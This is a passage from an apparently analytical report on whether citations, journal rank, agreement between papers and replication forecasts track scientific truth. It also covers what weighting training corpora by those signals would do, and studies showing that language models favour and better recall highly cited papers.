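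Novel papers also appeared in less prestigious journals. The impact factor of those journals, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was 18% lower than for comparable conventional papers. Wang and colleagues think leading journals may turn novel papers away because they bring in few early citations. Researchers may also have chosen to submit them elsewhere, and we can't tell from the figures which happened. Either way, a developer who weighted papers by journal prestige instead of by citation count would still give novel papers less weight.

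Asking specialists in the same field might not help either. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers were more likely to reach the top 1% by citations from other fields, but not by citations from their own field.

The papers this measure counts as novel only partly overlap with those that present correct new views. A paper that applies a standard statistical method to nurses' shift patterns may count as novel because it cites two journals together for the first time, even if it contradicts nobody. A large trial showing that a popular heart drug doesn't work may score zero because it cites the usual cardiology journals. The study shows that early citation counts underrate unusual combinations of knowledge, but it doesn't show that they also underrate unwelcome results.

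### What newer studies add

Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, studied 34,363,623 papers from 1900 to 2020 and found that the kind of novelty matters. They built networks of scientific concepts, linking two concepts when a paper first combined them. They call a paper a gap-opener if it adds a link that closes a loop around concepts that nobody has yet connected directly.

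One example is Leonard Adleman's 1994 paper, in which he used DNA molecules to solve a problem about finding a route through a network. Computing work on DNA and research on such routes were already connected indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and the theory of logic circuits. Adleman connected them directly. In 1997 two other researchers simulated logic circuits with DNA, which directly connected computing work on DNA to one of the fields in between.

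Gap-openers made up 0.84% of papers. The table compares both gap-openers and papers with other new pairings to papers that made no new pairing. Kedrick and colleagues adjusted for year, field, team size and number of references.

| | Citations after 5 years | Citations after 20 years | Odds of reaching the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-openers | 6.1% fewer | 31.4% more | 57% higher |
| Other new pairings | 1.9% fewer | 6.0% more | No clear difference |

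The early deficit turned into an advantage after about eight years for both groups. This broadly confirms Wang and colleagues' finding, but it suggests that a paper gains little from a new combination alone, even in the long run. Kedrick and colleagues repeated the analysis in five other databases and again found that gap-openers were more likely to reach the top 1%. In several of those databases, other new pairings also had an advantage, usually a smaller one. The replications concern eventual impact, so the evidence for the delay comes mainly from the original data.

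These figures allow a rough estimate of the distortion. Suppose a developer weights papers in proportion to their citations after five years, and that citations after twenty years are the right measure of importance. The average gap-opener would get 0.94 times the weight of a comparable paper when it should get 1.31 times, so its relative weight would be about 29% too low. For other new pairings the shortfall would be about 7%. Individual papers vary widely around these averages. Adleman's paper had 253 citations within five years, and Sumio Iijima's 1991 report on carbon nanotubes, another gap-opener, had 602. Optical coherence tomography, also published in 1991, took more than a decade to become the standard way of imaging the retina.

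The loss also affects only recent papers. Van Raan and Winnink found that the medical literature grew by about 3% a year. At that rate, papers less than eight years old make up about a fifth of all papers. If a developer weighted papers by total citations to date, nearly all of that fifth would be at a disadvantage because they have had less time to be cited, and the novel ones would be penalised further.

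A smaller study found an early advantage, rather than a penalty, for articles that combine distant topics. Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Novelty*, examined 41,623 articles on charities and nonprofit organisations. Articles that introduced a new topic received no more citations within five years than others did, but those that linked distant topics did better straight away. Going from the lowest to the highest possible score for such links predicted about 73% more citations. The difference from findings of an early penalty may come from the field, which is young and draws on many disciplines, or from the outcome measured, since Ai and colleagues compared citation counts in general and not the chance of reaching the top 1%.

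Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, used a language model to classify 15,322 papers in *Nature Communications* by what their authors presented as new. Papers with only new results received about 19% more citations in five years than papers that combined new theory, methods and results. This might mean that readers are slower to accept new theory, but five years is too short to show whether the combined papers catch up later. The classification was also imperfect, and all the papers had already passed review at a prominent journal, so the most unwelcome ones may be missing.

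### Papers that nobody ever notices

All these estimates include only work that was eventually recognised. A correct and important paper that nobody ever cites looks the same in the data as a worthless one. Glänzel and colleagues followed papers from 1980 and found that 21.5% of them, about 97,000, still had no citations by the end of 2000. Most of these probably deserved little attention, but nobody has checked.

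The number of important papers that are still neglected depends on the chance $q$ that such a paper is ever discovered. If $N$ papers have been discovered late, the expected total, discovered or not, is $N/q$. For the 60 late successes from 1980, that total would be 120 if $q$ were one in two and 6,000 if it were one in a hundred. Citation data can't provide $q$, because they contain only the papers that were discovered.

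The most extreme case in van Raan's first search suggests that recognition depends partly on luck. In 1986 Larry Romans published a model in supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between particles. The paper had no citations for ten years and then 64 in four years. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski independently found the phenomenon it described, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Without that colleague, the paper might still be obscure. Physicists would still have learned the idea from Polchinski, so a correct idea can become known even if a paper that proposed it is overlooked.

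A paper can also become famous late without being right. Most physicists now reject the conclusion that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen drew, because later experiments ruled out the kind of theory they hoped would complete quantum mechanics. Their paper became famous because it described a strange connection between distant particles that turned out to be real and useful. In Wang and colleagues' data, a novel paper with a false conclusion would count as a success if enough people cited it, even if many cited it to explain why it was wrong.

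## Do citations and agreement track truth?

Citation counts do little to predict which findings will hold up when researchers repeat published studies. Agreement between papers is more informative, but only if the papers come from separate groups. Specialists who forecast the outcome study by study do better than chance, and software has recently begun to do so too, though less reliably than the specialists.

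### What a replication can show

Testing whether a credibility signal tracks truth requires a measure of truth that doesn't depend on the signal. The closest one available on a large scale is replication, which means testing a published claim again with new data. The broadest recent set of replications comes from SCORE, a social and behavioural science programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

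Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues sampled positive findings published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 journals, and completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). By the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. In 40.4% the replication found no significant effect, and in 9.7% it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Small samples don't explain most of the failures, since the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The replications could still have missed real effects that were much smaller.

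The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original data as evidence for their own result. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. A claim can fail that test and still be true, for instance if a teaching method works but helps half as much as the first study reported.

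Replication is an imperfect test of truth. A true finding may fail to replicate by chance, or because the new study differs from the original in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to test political behaviour. Someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. A successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may share a faulty measure or a wrong interpretation. Trials repeatedly and correctly showed that acid-reducing drugs heal ulcers, but it was wrong to infer from this that acid was the main cause.

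Tyner and colleagues didn't examine whether citations or journal rank predicted the outcomes. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues, compared SCORE's measures with one another. The repeatability of a claim was only weakly related to other possible indicators of credibility. Ignoring sign, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.55, with a median of 0.08. That median combines different indicators, so the clearest evidence on citations comes from older replication projects.

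### Do papers that fail to replicate get more citations?

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used three of those projects. One had repeated psychology experiments, one economics experiments, and one social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Across 80 papers, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that succeeded, and gained about 16 more per year.

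Both figures are differences, but press accounts reported them as multiples. Lab Manager's *Research That Is Less Likely to Be True Is Cited More*, an edited university press release, says the failed papers were cited "153 times more". The original paper's phrase "cited almost 16 times more per year" is easy to misread in the same way, though the next sentence makes clear that it means 16 extra citations. The gap is still substantial. At the time, a typical article in *Nature* or *Science* got about 40 citations a year, and one in the leading psychology journals got between three and six.

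Publishing the failed replications did not close the gap. In a sample of later papers that cited the failed findings, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% mentioned the failure. They also found that specialists had predicted many of the failures. Before the replications, researchers had bet on the results in prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as a forecast. Papers with a lower forecast chance of replicating had more citations. The specialists' doubts helped predict which findings would fail, but a developer who looked only at citation counts would have missed them.

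Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and that interesting results attract citations. They note that their data can't establish this cause.

Other researchers found no such gap. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi concluded in 2020 that papers which fail to replicate "circulate through the literature as quickly as replicating papers" (quoted in Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations*). *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) reexamined Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data and disputed their result.

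Part of the dispute is over Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's use of a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. In the data Raff analysed, the mean was 438 citations, so the standard deviation should have been about 21, but it was about 710. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's regressions of total citations used robust standard errors, which allow for the extra spread, so this objection is weaker than it looks. But with counts this uneven, a few very highly cited papers can determine the average.

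The choice of papers probably matters more. Raff found 139 papers in the data and couldn't work out how the original analysis had arrived at 80. The three projects covered 100 psychology studies, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, which makes 139. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's charts cover only the psychology papers on which researchers had placed bets. This may explain the difference, since 41 such papers plus the 39 from the other two projects would make 80. If so, their result leaves out 59 psychology papers, or 42% of the whole set.

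Pooling fields creates a further problem. About 62% of the *Nature* and *Science* papers replicated, compared with 39% of the psychology papers, and papers in *Nature* and *Science* also collect far more citations. Anyone who puts them in one pool will tend to find that replicable papers are cited more, even if citations are useless for predicting replication within each group. When Raff ran pooled models on all 139 papers, the relationship was absent with citation counts from Google Scholar and positive with counts from Semantic Scholar. (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy avoided this trap by giving each project its own baseline.)

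Raff's preferred model estimates the relationship between reproducibility and citations separately for each field and follows citations year by year. It showed no relationship in economics, psychology or the social science papers, and a positive one in medicine. Machine-learning papers that Raff recorded as reproducible also received more citations, though Raff chose many of them out of personal interest. The fields may differ because someone who cites a machine-learning method has often tried to use it and will probably drop it if it doesn't work, whereas a psychologist can cite a striking experiment for years without repeating it.

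Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, analyzed more replications, with 190 attempts from eight sources, mostly from psychology. Of these, 42% succeeded. Their estimate implies that a paper with ten times as many citations as an otherwise similar one would have a 46% chance of replicating instead of 42%. The uncertainty range for the 46% figure is 34% to 58%, so a modest relationship in either direction remains possible.

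Dougherty and Horne found journal rank no more useful. Papers in journals with higher impact factors were, if anything, less likely to replicate, but the evidence was too weak to show whether the relationship was real. In a separate analysis of 45,144 articles, the rate of statistical errors that changed a conclusion fell from about 4 per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under 2 in the highest. But the evidence behind the significant results was slightly weaker in the higher-ranked journals. Dougherty and Horne consider all these relationships too small to be useful for judging an individual paper.

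There is therefore little evidence that citations distinguish true findings from false ones, at least in psychology and economics. A developer who weighted papers in those fields by their citations would change the emphasis of a corpus without making it noticeably more accurate. All these studies compare papers that had already passed peer review, mostly at prominent journals, so they don't show how well citations or links would separate a journal article from a website that sells apricot kernels as a cancer cure. Acceptance is probably a much better guide in that kind of comparison.

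### When many papers agree

A paper can cite another for its method, its fame or its mistakes, so counting how many papers report the same finding is a more direct measure of support than counting citations. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this measure on claims about drugs and genes, such as that the chemical benzo(a)pyrene decreases the expression of the gene SLC22A3.

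The claims came from a database that curators had compiled from journal articles. The study compared them with results from LINCS L1000, an automated experiment that measured how tens of thousands of compounds change gene expression in human cells. The two sources had 51,292 claims in common. A claim counted as replicated if the experiment found a change in the same direction as the paper reported, so a baseless claim would still pass about half the time.

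Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. For 59% of the claims, the experiment gave no consistent direction across cell types, doses and durations. Danchev and colleagues set those claims aside and sorted the rest by their support in the literature. The last column of the table shows how much more often claims replicated than expected by chance. The third column counts all claims, including those with no consistent direction.

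| Support in the literature | Typical number of papers | Claims | Replication relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 7 | 325 | 45.5% higher |
| High | 3 | 1,083 | 34.5% higher |
| Moderate | 2 | 3,743 | 16.2% higher |
| Low | 1 | 46,064 | 19.0% higher |
| More papers against than for | – | 77 | 28.9% lower |

If chance is 50%, roughly 73% of the claims with very high support replicated, compared with about 60% of those with low support. A second paper made no visible difference, but a third did. The 73% estimate is imprecise, with a range from about 61% to 87%.

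So agreement does track truth here, but it can't help with most claims, because 89% of them had only one supporting paper. A developer who gave single-paper claims little weight would demote most of the correct claims in the database along with most of the wrong ones. Claims that eventually gained high or very high support replicated 72% of the time, but nobody could have identified them by counting papers when each had only its first.

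Danchev and colleagues then asked who had written the agreeing papers. They call a research community centralised if a few people are authors on many of the papers about a claim. Among 2,493 claims with support from several papers, the odds of replication were 64% lower in the most centralised communities than in the least centralised. A widely supported claim had about a 45% higher predicted chance of replicating if a decentralised community had studied it. If a centralised community had studied it, the predicted chance was about the same as for a claim from a single paper.

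This is partly because people seldom contradict themselves. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% if they didn't. Centralised communities also tended to use the same methods and cite the same earlier work, so an error in a shared method could appear in every paper. A developer who counts agreeing documents would treat ten papers from one laboratory and its collaborators as ten pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one.

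The study is observational, and some effects may attract many independent groups because they are easy to detect. Danchev and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions. They also found that claims in more prominent journals replicated more often, the opposite of what Dougherty and Horne's figures suggest for psychology. A developer therefore couldn't assume that journal rank means the same thing in every field.

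### How unpublished results turn false claims into facts

Even fully independent groups can appear to agree on something false if they publish only some of their results. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2018), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, built a mathematical model of this. Researchers test a claim again and again. A test of a false claim comes out positive with probability $\alpha$, and a test of a true claim comes out negative with probability $\beta$. Researchers publish every positive result but only a fraction $\rho$ of the negative ones. The share of positive results among the published tests of a false claim is then

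$$\omega_F = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\rho}$$

Readers know the error rates but don't realise that negative results are missing. After each paper they update the odds that the claim is true, multiplying them by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ for a positive result and by $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ for a negative one. Once their confidence passes an upper threshold, they accept the claim as fact and testing stops. If their confidence falls below a lower one, they discard the claim.

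Suppose that the false-positive rate $\alpha$ is 5%, the false-negative rate $\beta$ is 40%, and researchers publish all of their positive results but only a tenth of their negative ones. Out of 100 tests of a false claim, 5 are positive by chance and 95 are negative, so the published record contains 5 positive results and 9 or 10 negative ones, or about one positive for every two negatives. A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.42. One positive and two negative papers together multiply the odds by 12 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 2.1, so a typical set of three papers roughly doubles the odds in favour of a false claim even though two of the three contradict it.

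If readers begin undecided and accept a claim at 99% confidence or reject it at 1%, the equations give these results:

| Share of negative results published | False claims that become accepted facts |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5% |
| One in five | 28% |
| One in ten | 78% |

True claims become accepted about 99% of the time or more in every row. Publication bias in this model causes false claims to be accepted but seldom prevents true ones from being accepted.

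The lower rows are plausible. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative. They wrote up another 5 to look positive.

Demanding stronger evidence doesn't solve the problem when so few negative results are published. If each new paper on average raises confidence in a false claim, waiting for more papers only makes its acceptance more certain. Nissen and colleagues also looked at researchers who try several analyses and report the one that works. If the real false-positive rate is 25% but readers believe it is 5%, false claims can become accepted even if researchers publish every result.

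The model probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it keeps $\rho$, the probability that a negative result is published, fixed. A negative result about a widely believed claim is surprising, and so easier to publish. Nissen and colleagues describe a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that linked symmetrical bodies to success in mating. The first papers all reported strong effects, and negative results appeared in growing numbers only after the idea had become well known. When Nissen and colleagues let $\rho$ rise with confidence in the claim, far fewer false claims were accepted as facts.

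Danchev and colleagues' data partly fit the model. In their database, 93% of the published findings agreed on the direction of an effect, but the automated experiment found a consistent direction for only 41% of the claims. They suspect that researchers had left contrary results unpublished. Widely supported claims still replicated best, however, so they conclude that agreement is misleading mainly where a few overlapping groups dominate.

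When a false claim has become established in this way, the correct heterodox claim is usually just that the effect doesn't exist. Most of the studies that would support this are unpublished, so no weighting of the published literature can recover them. A developer who favours the established claim's many supporting papers would further reduce the influence of the few published negative results.

### Forecasting which claims will hold up

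A reader can judge a study's sample, its methods and how plausible its result is, none of which a citation count measures directly. SCORE hired two teams to collect such judgements on 3,000 papers. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. The other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their individual estimates.

*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), an overview by the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated SCORE, gives success rates of 76% for Replication Markets and 78% for repliCATS. These are each method's best results. Mody and 33 co-authors report the full results in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. Replication Markets classified a median of 73% of outcomes correctly (range 68% to 76%), and repliCATS a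 median of 68% (range 59% to 78%). Guessing would be right about half the time. The forecasts could be checked against only 37 replications, so a rate of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

A smaller test gave similar results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication outcomes. The correlation for surveys was 0.26, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The team concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting its outcome.

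Forecasts by people are too slow and expensive for a training corpus of billions of documents, so a developer would need software. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated systems that SCORE funded, including a market in which bots were the traders. Their designers built all three to predict the judgements of human experts. The systems matched the spread of those judgements moderately well, but they could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. A system that has learned to imitate expert opinion may reproduce its overall pattern without learning what makes it accurate.

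The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to the public in a competition called the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams received the results of earlier replications to train on, and gave each new claim a probability $f$ of replicating. The organisers scored them with the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who knows nothing and answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

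| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth minus that of the bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the second round, about 78% of the claims that teams rated in their top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, reports that the median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. SCORE's human forecasters were still more accurate.

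The third round, in 2026, was less encouraging. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* attributes much of the decline to overconfidence, since claims that the teams rated as nearly certain to replicate often failed. The earlier claims came from SCORE, where about half replicated, while the new ones came from a project on health behaviour, where 46% did. Software tuned to the fields in SCORE may have applied the patterns it learned there to health behaviour. With only 41 claims, chance could also explain some of the decline.

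The table slightly overstates how well the teams did, because it uses each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known. The Center for Open Science wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them. A forecaster could reach 0.20 by being 72% sure about every claim and right 72% of the time.

Software that reads a paper's text can also score well for the wrong reasons. Youyou and colleagues trained a model on 388 replicated studies and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) found that the model's training data contained duplicate papers and that its predictions also varied with writing style. The quality classifiers that developers already use have the same weakness.

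None of these tests separated unorthodox claims from ordinary ones. Forecasters judge a result partly by how plausible it sounds. This usually helps, because most surprising findings turn out to be wrong, but it counts against the surprising findings that are correct. In 1984, a prediction market of stomach specialists would probably have bet against Marshall and Warren, and a replication would then have been better evidence than the bets.

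## Do language models favour cited work and authoritative sources?

Language models recall much-cited papers far more accurately than obscure ones, and the references they produce from memory are mostly to famous work. Memory only partly explains this preference. When researchers give several models a set of papers with every sign of status hidden, the models still pick much the same ones, but changing only the signs of status changes many of their picks. Nobody has traced any of this to credibility weighting, and some of it would happen without such weighting.

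### Why models recall famous papers better

A much-cited paper's title and author names appear many times in a training corpus. Every later paper that cites it repeats them, and course notes and blogs may too. Each repetition gives the model another chance to learn them.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, measured the effect on 9,108 papers from eight disciplines, spread over 13 levels of citation. They gave three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each paper's title and year and asked for its authors, without web search. They scored an answer by counting correct names ($M$), invented names ($H$) and missing authors ($U$):

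$$\text{Error} = \frac{H + U}{M + H + U}$$

If a paper has three authors and the model names two of them plus one person who isn't an author, the error is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1 + 1), or 0.5.

For papers with at most two citations, the average error was above 0.98 for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was about 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude. The odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of a paper's citations, after adjusting for its field, year, title length and number of authors. Papers with two citations or fewer made up 37% of the 1.92 million papers from which the sample was drawn.

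Citation counts stand in here for how often a paper appears in the training corpus. Zhong and colleagues checked this by searching two large open corpora for the titles and first authors of 6,048 papers. Papers with up to four citations hardly ever appeared, and the average number of matches rose, somewhat unevenly, with citations. The corpora behind GPT-4o and Claude are secret, so the link for those models is inferred from the open corpora.

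In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) studied which details a model learns first by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references it gave, 15 were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 were to papers that don't exist. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). It began to climb at around 90 citations and levelled off near 1,200, where GPT-4.1 reproduced the bibliographic record almost word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced titles and first authors accurately at much lower citation counts than journal names and page numbers. These thresholds are imprecise because they come from only 100 references in one field. GPT-4.1 also chose which papers to name, and their median citation count was 818, so the sample contains few obscure papers.

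A model that can't name a paper's authors may still have learned something about the paper. Zhong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose each paper's authors from four lists. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100, it scored 79 even for papers with at most two citations. Some of that could come from knowing who works on which subject. The score fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed far above chance. Obscurity seems to make a paper hard for a model to recall more often than it stops the model learning about it. A model might therefore recognise a neglected finding that a user describes, yet rarely bring it up unprompted.

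These experiments measure how well models recall papers. A model may recall a claim much better than it recalls the paper that first made it, as with Pearson's method.

### Which papers do models cite from memory?

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) compared references from GPT-4o with those chosen by human authors. The researchers gave the model the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. Of the roughly 275,000 it produced, 43% matched a record in a large bibliographic database. About 90% of these matches were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the human references.

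Invented references have no citations to count, so the comparison covers only papers that GPT-4o remembered well enough to name, and those tend to be famous. To allow for this, Algaba and colleagues compared them with an equal number of the most-cited human references from the same paper. The model's references still had a higher median citation count. But a list produced from memory can't fully show whether the model prefers famous papers or is just unable to name the others.

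Only 9% of the existing works GPT-4o suggested appeared in the paper's own reference list, so it wasn't simply reciting reference lists. The existing works it suggested were about as close to the paper's subject as the ones humans chose. However, 29% of them recurred across different papers, so GPT-4o kept drawing on a limited set of suggestions.

How biased a model looks depends on what researchers compare it with. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models for 50 important papers in each of four branches of AI and found that the suggested papers had fewer citations on average than the papers on an expert list. But the experts had built their list partly by sorting papers by citations, which treats citations as a measure of importance. The researchers also excluded any suggestion with fewer than 100 citations, so the study couldn't have detected a tendency to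 suggest obscure work.

When a model also writes the text around a citation, both the choice of references and the tone change. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences that cited other work, one at a time, from 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing. They gave six models the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. The models then wrote a replacement with the same number of references as the original sentence.

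Human authors contrasted their work with someone else's in 19% of these sentences, and the models did so in 11% to 17%. When the human sentence drew a contrast, the model's replacement also drew one only 35% to 51% of the time, and 12% to 31% of the time it endorsed the cited work instead. The models had so little context that they often couldn't know the author disagreed with anyone. That might explain why they wrote more neutral sentences, but not why five of the six endorsed other work more often than the human authors did. Giving one model, GPT-5.1, live web search left its softer tone essentially unchanged.

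The papers that the models endorsed had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those that humans endorsed. When drawing a contrast, the models cited work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than humans did. Human authors tend to argue with recent, less-cited papers, so a new rival idea would get less attention from the models, even as a target of criticism. In this field, though, a contrasting citation often just identifies a competing method that the citing paper's own method outperformed.

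Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, while the models cited those people at most 1.6% of the time, a difference that may help outsiders. Liu and colleagues could measure this only for authors whose collaborations they could trace, which covered about a quarter of the human citations.

### Eleven models, 120 papers and no sign of status

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing the model every candidate paper would solve the problem, as it should if poor memory were the only cause. The study used 120 real papers, each with 50 to 500 citations, on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts, invented the authors' names, reassigned the years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts.

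Each of 120 prompts gave the models a random panel of 30 papers and asked for a short review or an opinion piece that cited at most ten of them. Without that limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 and showed no detectable preference. For comparison, the researchers simulated picking the same number of papers at random from the same panels.

When papers were chosen with no preference among them, the most-cited tenth received 15.6% of the citations. This is above 10% because some papers get more than their share by chance, and those papers make up the top tenth. All eleven models gave the top tenth a far larger share, and the table shows seven of these models.

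| Model | Citations to the top tenth | Papers never cited, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Indifferent choice | 15.6% | 0 |

The last column is the more striking one. A given prompt shows a given paper with probability 30/120, and an indifferent chooser then cites it with probability 10/30. The chance that all 120 prompts pass it over is

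$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{120} \approx 0.00003$$

A model picking at random at that rate would leave at least one of the 120 papers uncited in only about one run in 300. Each paper came up about 30 times, but the models left between 2 and 20 papers uncited.

The models also largely agreed on which papers to favour. The average correlation between two models' rankings was between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on the correction for noise. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. Of the papers on the panels, 19% were not cited by any of the eleven models.

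Using several models therefore only partly reduces the excess concentration. Drawing equally on all eleven left 72% of it, while using only the least concentrated model left about 60%. The best possible mixture left about 55%, mainly because it excluded the eight models that concentrated most.

### Would experts have chosen the same papers?

The models might simply have recognised the most relevant papers. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues asked eight specialists to choose from the same panels for 53 of the prompts. The specialists gave the top tenth 18.9% of their citations, close to the 18.7% expected under indifferent choice (a higher baseline than before, because luck matters more over fewer prompts). The models gave it between 24.5% and 31.9% on the same prompts. Unlike the specialists, the models also wrote a text, but their choices were about as concentrated when they only picked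 papers.

This comparison is the weakest part of the study, because one person completed 41 of the 53 panels. Choices that look random are also hard to interpret, since that person may have judged each panel afresh or may have chosen without much care across panels that listed 1,230 abstracts in all. The researchers report the same result without this person, but that leaves only 12 panels. They calculate that the test could have missed a shared preference among the specialists up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's. That rules out a strong shared preference in this small group, but is little evidence of how experts in general would choose.

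The models favoured papers on core methods and theory over papers that applied distillation to a particular problem, such as recognising objects in three dimensions. That preference could be reasonable for the task, since someone writing a general review might share it. But if every review follows the same ranking, some applied papers will never appear, however good they are.

### Content or remembered fame?

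The models weren't shown citation counts, so the counts can't have influenced them directly. Two further experiments narrow down what did. In one, eleven models reworded all the titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini chose again from the reworded versions. Its ranking hardly changed. For the four rewrites that best preserved the meaning while changing the wording, the correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.96 after correction for noise.

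In the other experiment, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different record, with a different invented author, year and set of positions on the panels. About 97% of GPT-5 mini's preference moved with the text. The result for GPT-4.1 mini was almost identical. Most of the small remainder came from the invented surnames, which contained no information about the papers.

So the preference depends on what a paper is about. Alemohammad and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations. The models may apply a similar standard for what makes a paper citable, or they may have learned the field's actual citation habits and recognise the famous ideas in any wording.

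A language model can still recognise a famous paper when the citation count is hidden. Zhong and colleagues predicted about 60% of the variation in papers' citations (on a logarithmic scale) from the internal activity of two open models that had just read each paper's title and year. The wording of the title alone predicted 13%. Suppressing this internal signal made the models worse at naming authors they otherwise got right. A model could use a similar signal when it chooses references, though nobody has tested that.

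Alemohammad and colleagues also added papers written by the models themselves to the catalogue, which no training corpus could have contained. Each model had stable favourites among these too, but the models agreed with each other much less. The correlation between their rankings was 0.20 for the new papers, compared with 0.68 for the real ones. This hints that the shared ranking of real papers did not come only from a common idea of what reads well, since that should have carried over better to the new papers. But the new papers were all reviews and opinion pieces, so they may have lacked the contrast between core and applied work on which the models had agreed.

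### What happens when models keep citing

Those new papers came from an experiment on repeated use, in which eight models worked through twelve rounds. After each round, the 120 texts that a model had written joined the catalogue from which the next panels were drawn. By the last round, real papers made up only 8% of the catalogue. The panels were always random, so being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again.

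On average, the models cited a real paper on 33% of its appearances in the first round and 63% in the last. One model reached 92%. Meanwhile they cited AI-written papers on about 27% to 34% of their appearances, close to what indifferent choice would give. The real papers' share of all citations still fell from 100% to 15.6%, because so few of them were left to cite. (It's a coincidence that this matches the indifferent figure from the first test.)

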